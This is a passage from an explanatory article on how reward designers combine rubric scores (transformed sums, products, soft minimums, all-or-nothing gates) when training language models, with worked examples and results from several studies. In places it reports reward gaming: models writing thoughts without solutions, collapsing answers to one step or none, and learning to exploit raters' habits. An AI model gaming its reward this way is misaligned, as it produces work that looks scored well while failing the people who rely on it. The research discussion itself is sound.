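A developer can also discourage compensation without a gate by transforming the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use this method to combine separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness:

R = log σ(r₁ − t₁) + … + log σ(rₙ − tₙ)

Here rᵢ is the response's score for quality i, and tᵢ is the score of a reference response that is good enough in that respect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(rᵢ − tᵢ) is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference on quality i. R is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it equals the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference in every respect, if the judgments of the different qualities are independent for a given prompt and response.

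Their example compares a balanced response with a lopsided one:

| Response | Chance of beating the reference on quality 1 | On quality 2 | Sum of untransformed scores | Chance of beating it on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The two responses have the same ordinary sum, but the balanced one gets a higher transformed reward. The transformed reward also increases very little when an excellent response gets slightly better. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the untransformed score but only 0.01 to the transformed one.

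The transformation limits how much a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another, because no quality can contribute more than 0. If a response merely matches the reference on a quality, that quality contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, so improving it can add at most 0.69. This is too little to make up for another quality that is far below its reference. But there is no cut-off at which all credit disappears, so a small error in a score has only a small effect.

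Wang and colleagues trained a model to be both helpful and harmless, using another language model to judge its responses. The transformed sum gave better results than the ordinary one at every strength they tried of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The developer still has to decide what counts as good enough. Wang and colleagues set that level for harmlessness using stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and for helpfulness at a score that about 15% of the original model's responses would exceed.

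### Steps in an argument

A sum works especially badly for proofs and calculations, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. Adding these rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as with the soft "and".

Multiplying the step scores can give a long solution a much lower reward than taking their minimum. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the product is 0.60 for a ten-step solution and 0.36 for a 20-step solution, while the minimum is 0.95 for both. The product better estimates the chance that the whole solution is right, but it can penalize a writer for dividing the same argument into smaller steps, unless those steps are correspondingly more certain.

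The method in *Stop Summation*, where summed step scores had led a model to write thoughts without solutions, uses a soft version of the minimum. It multiplies each step's score rᵢ by this weight:

weightᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

The lower a step's score, the larger its weight. As the setting T approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1. For three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the worst step already has a weight of 0.999 at T = 0.1.

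Models trained with this reward performed as well as models trained with checks of the final answer, after about 30% as many training steps. The reward didn't completely stop the model from gaming it, and some responses shrank to a single step or to none. The best model's reward combined the step scores with checks of the final answer on a tenth of the problems.

### When almost every response fails

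Strict rules can also leave a model with too little to learn from. Many of these studies use GRPO, a training method that generates several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a strict rule gives all the responses the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and the model meets each one 70% of the time, independently. A response meets all ten only 2.8% of the time. In a group of eight responses, there is about an 80% chance that all eight fail, so an all-or-nothing reward gives every response the same score on about four prompts out of five. Summing the scores for the ten criteria would nearly always distinguish some of the responses.

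The experiments show the same problem. When ProRubric put all its criteria into a single group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite search queries, reports that yes-or-no rewards differed within only 6.5% of sets. A more detailed reward based on the search results fixed this, but the rewritten queries produced no better searches than the originals. The searches improved once the reward included experts' criteria, so a reward has to measure the right things as well as vary.

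How much an all-or-nothing reward hurts depends on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), models learned to put the pieces of a document back in order. For one model, rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as giving partial credit, but for another it worked much worse.

An all-or-nothing reward can even be the best choice. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained a model to follow complex instructions and compared three rewards:

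| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 if the response meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 58.1 |
| Half all-or-nothing, half share of criteria met | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 53.6 |

The paper suggests that the strict reward did best because the benchmark also requires responses to meet every criterion. It also suggests that the judge's errors on individual criteria may add noise to the share of criteria met. With hard gates, by contrast, one error can remove all the credit. The paper doesn't test which effect is larger.

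Partial credit also has a drawback, which *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls ambiguity. Two responses that each meet half of the constraints get the same reward, even if one followed the user's main request and the other only got the formatting right.

### The raters' rule or the task's?

A reward meant to predict raters' verdicts should combine the scores as raters do, including their mistakes, while one meant to train a model to do a job well should combine them as the job requires. If raters overlook confident errors or favor longer answers when they see two side by side, training a model to match their verdicts teaches it to exploit those habits.

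A developer can choose a rule by asking how a failure in one part affects the value of the others. In a literature survey, each relevant finding is useful even if another is missing, which favors a sum. Consistent with this, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric on a benchmark of research questions (62.9 against 61.1), though the difference varied between training runs. In a proof, a wrong step undermines the steps that depend on it, so a product or a minimum makes more sense. For the baby with a fever, leaving out advice about urgent care can be dangerous however good the rest is, so that criterion should be a gate, while the minor points can be summed.

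The right rule can depend on how the response will be used. If a student will read Response A and discuss it with a teacher, the five true sentences about the seasons keep most of their value, and a moderate penalty for the false one seems right. If the response will go into a printed answer key, any false statement should disqualify it until someone corrects it.

Sometimes the task doesn't settle how the scores should be combined. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with the weighted sum made science answers more complete but also more repetitive and less focused. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose these answers over the untrained model's in 262 of 300 comparisons. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's answers in 151 and the trained model's in 15, with the rest undecided. An expert collecting material might agree with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while a reader with five minutes might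 agree with GPT-5.6-luna.

Raters can help with this choice even if the reward doesn't copy their verdicts. A developer could find pairs of medical answers where one scores higher under the sum and the other scores higher under a gate, and ask physicians which answer they would want a patient to receive. The physicians should know about any errors in the answers, as in the test proposed for Response A.
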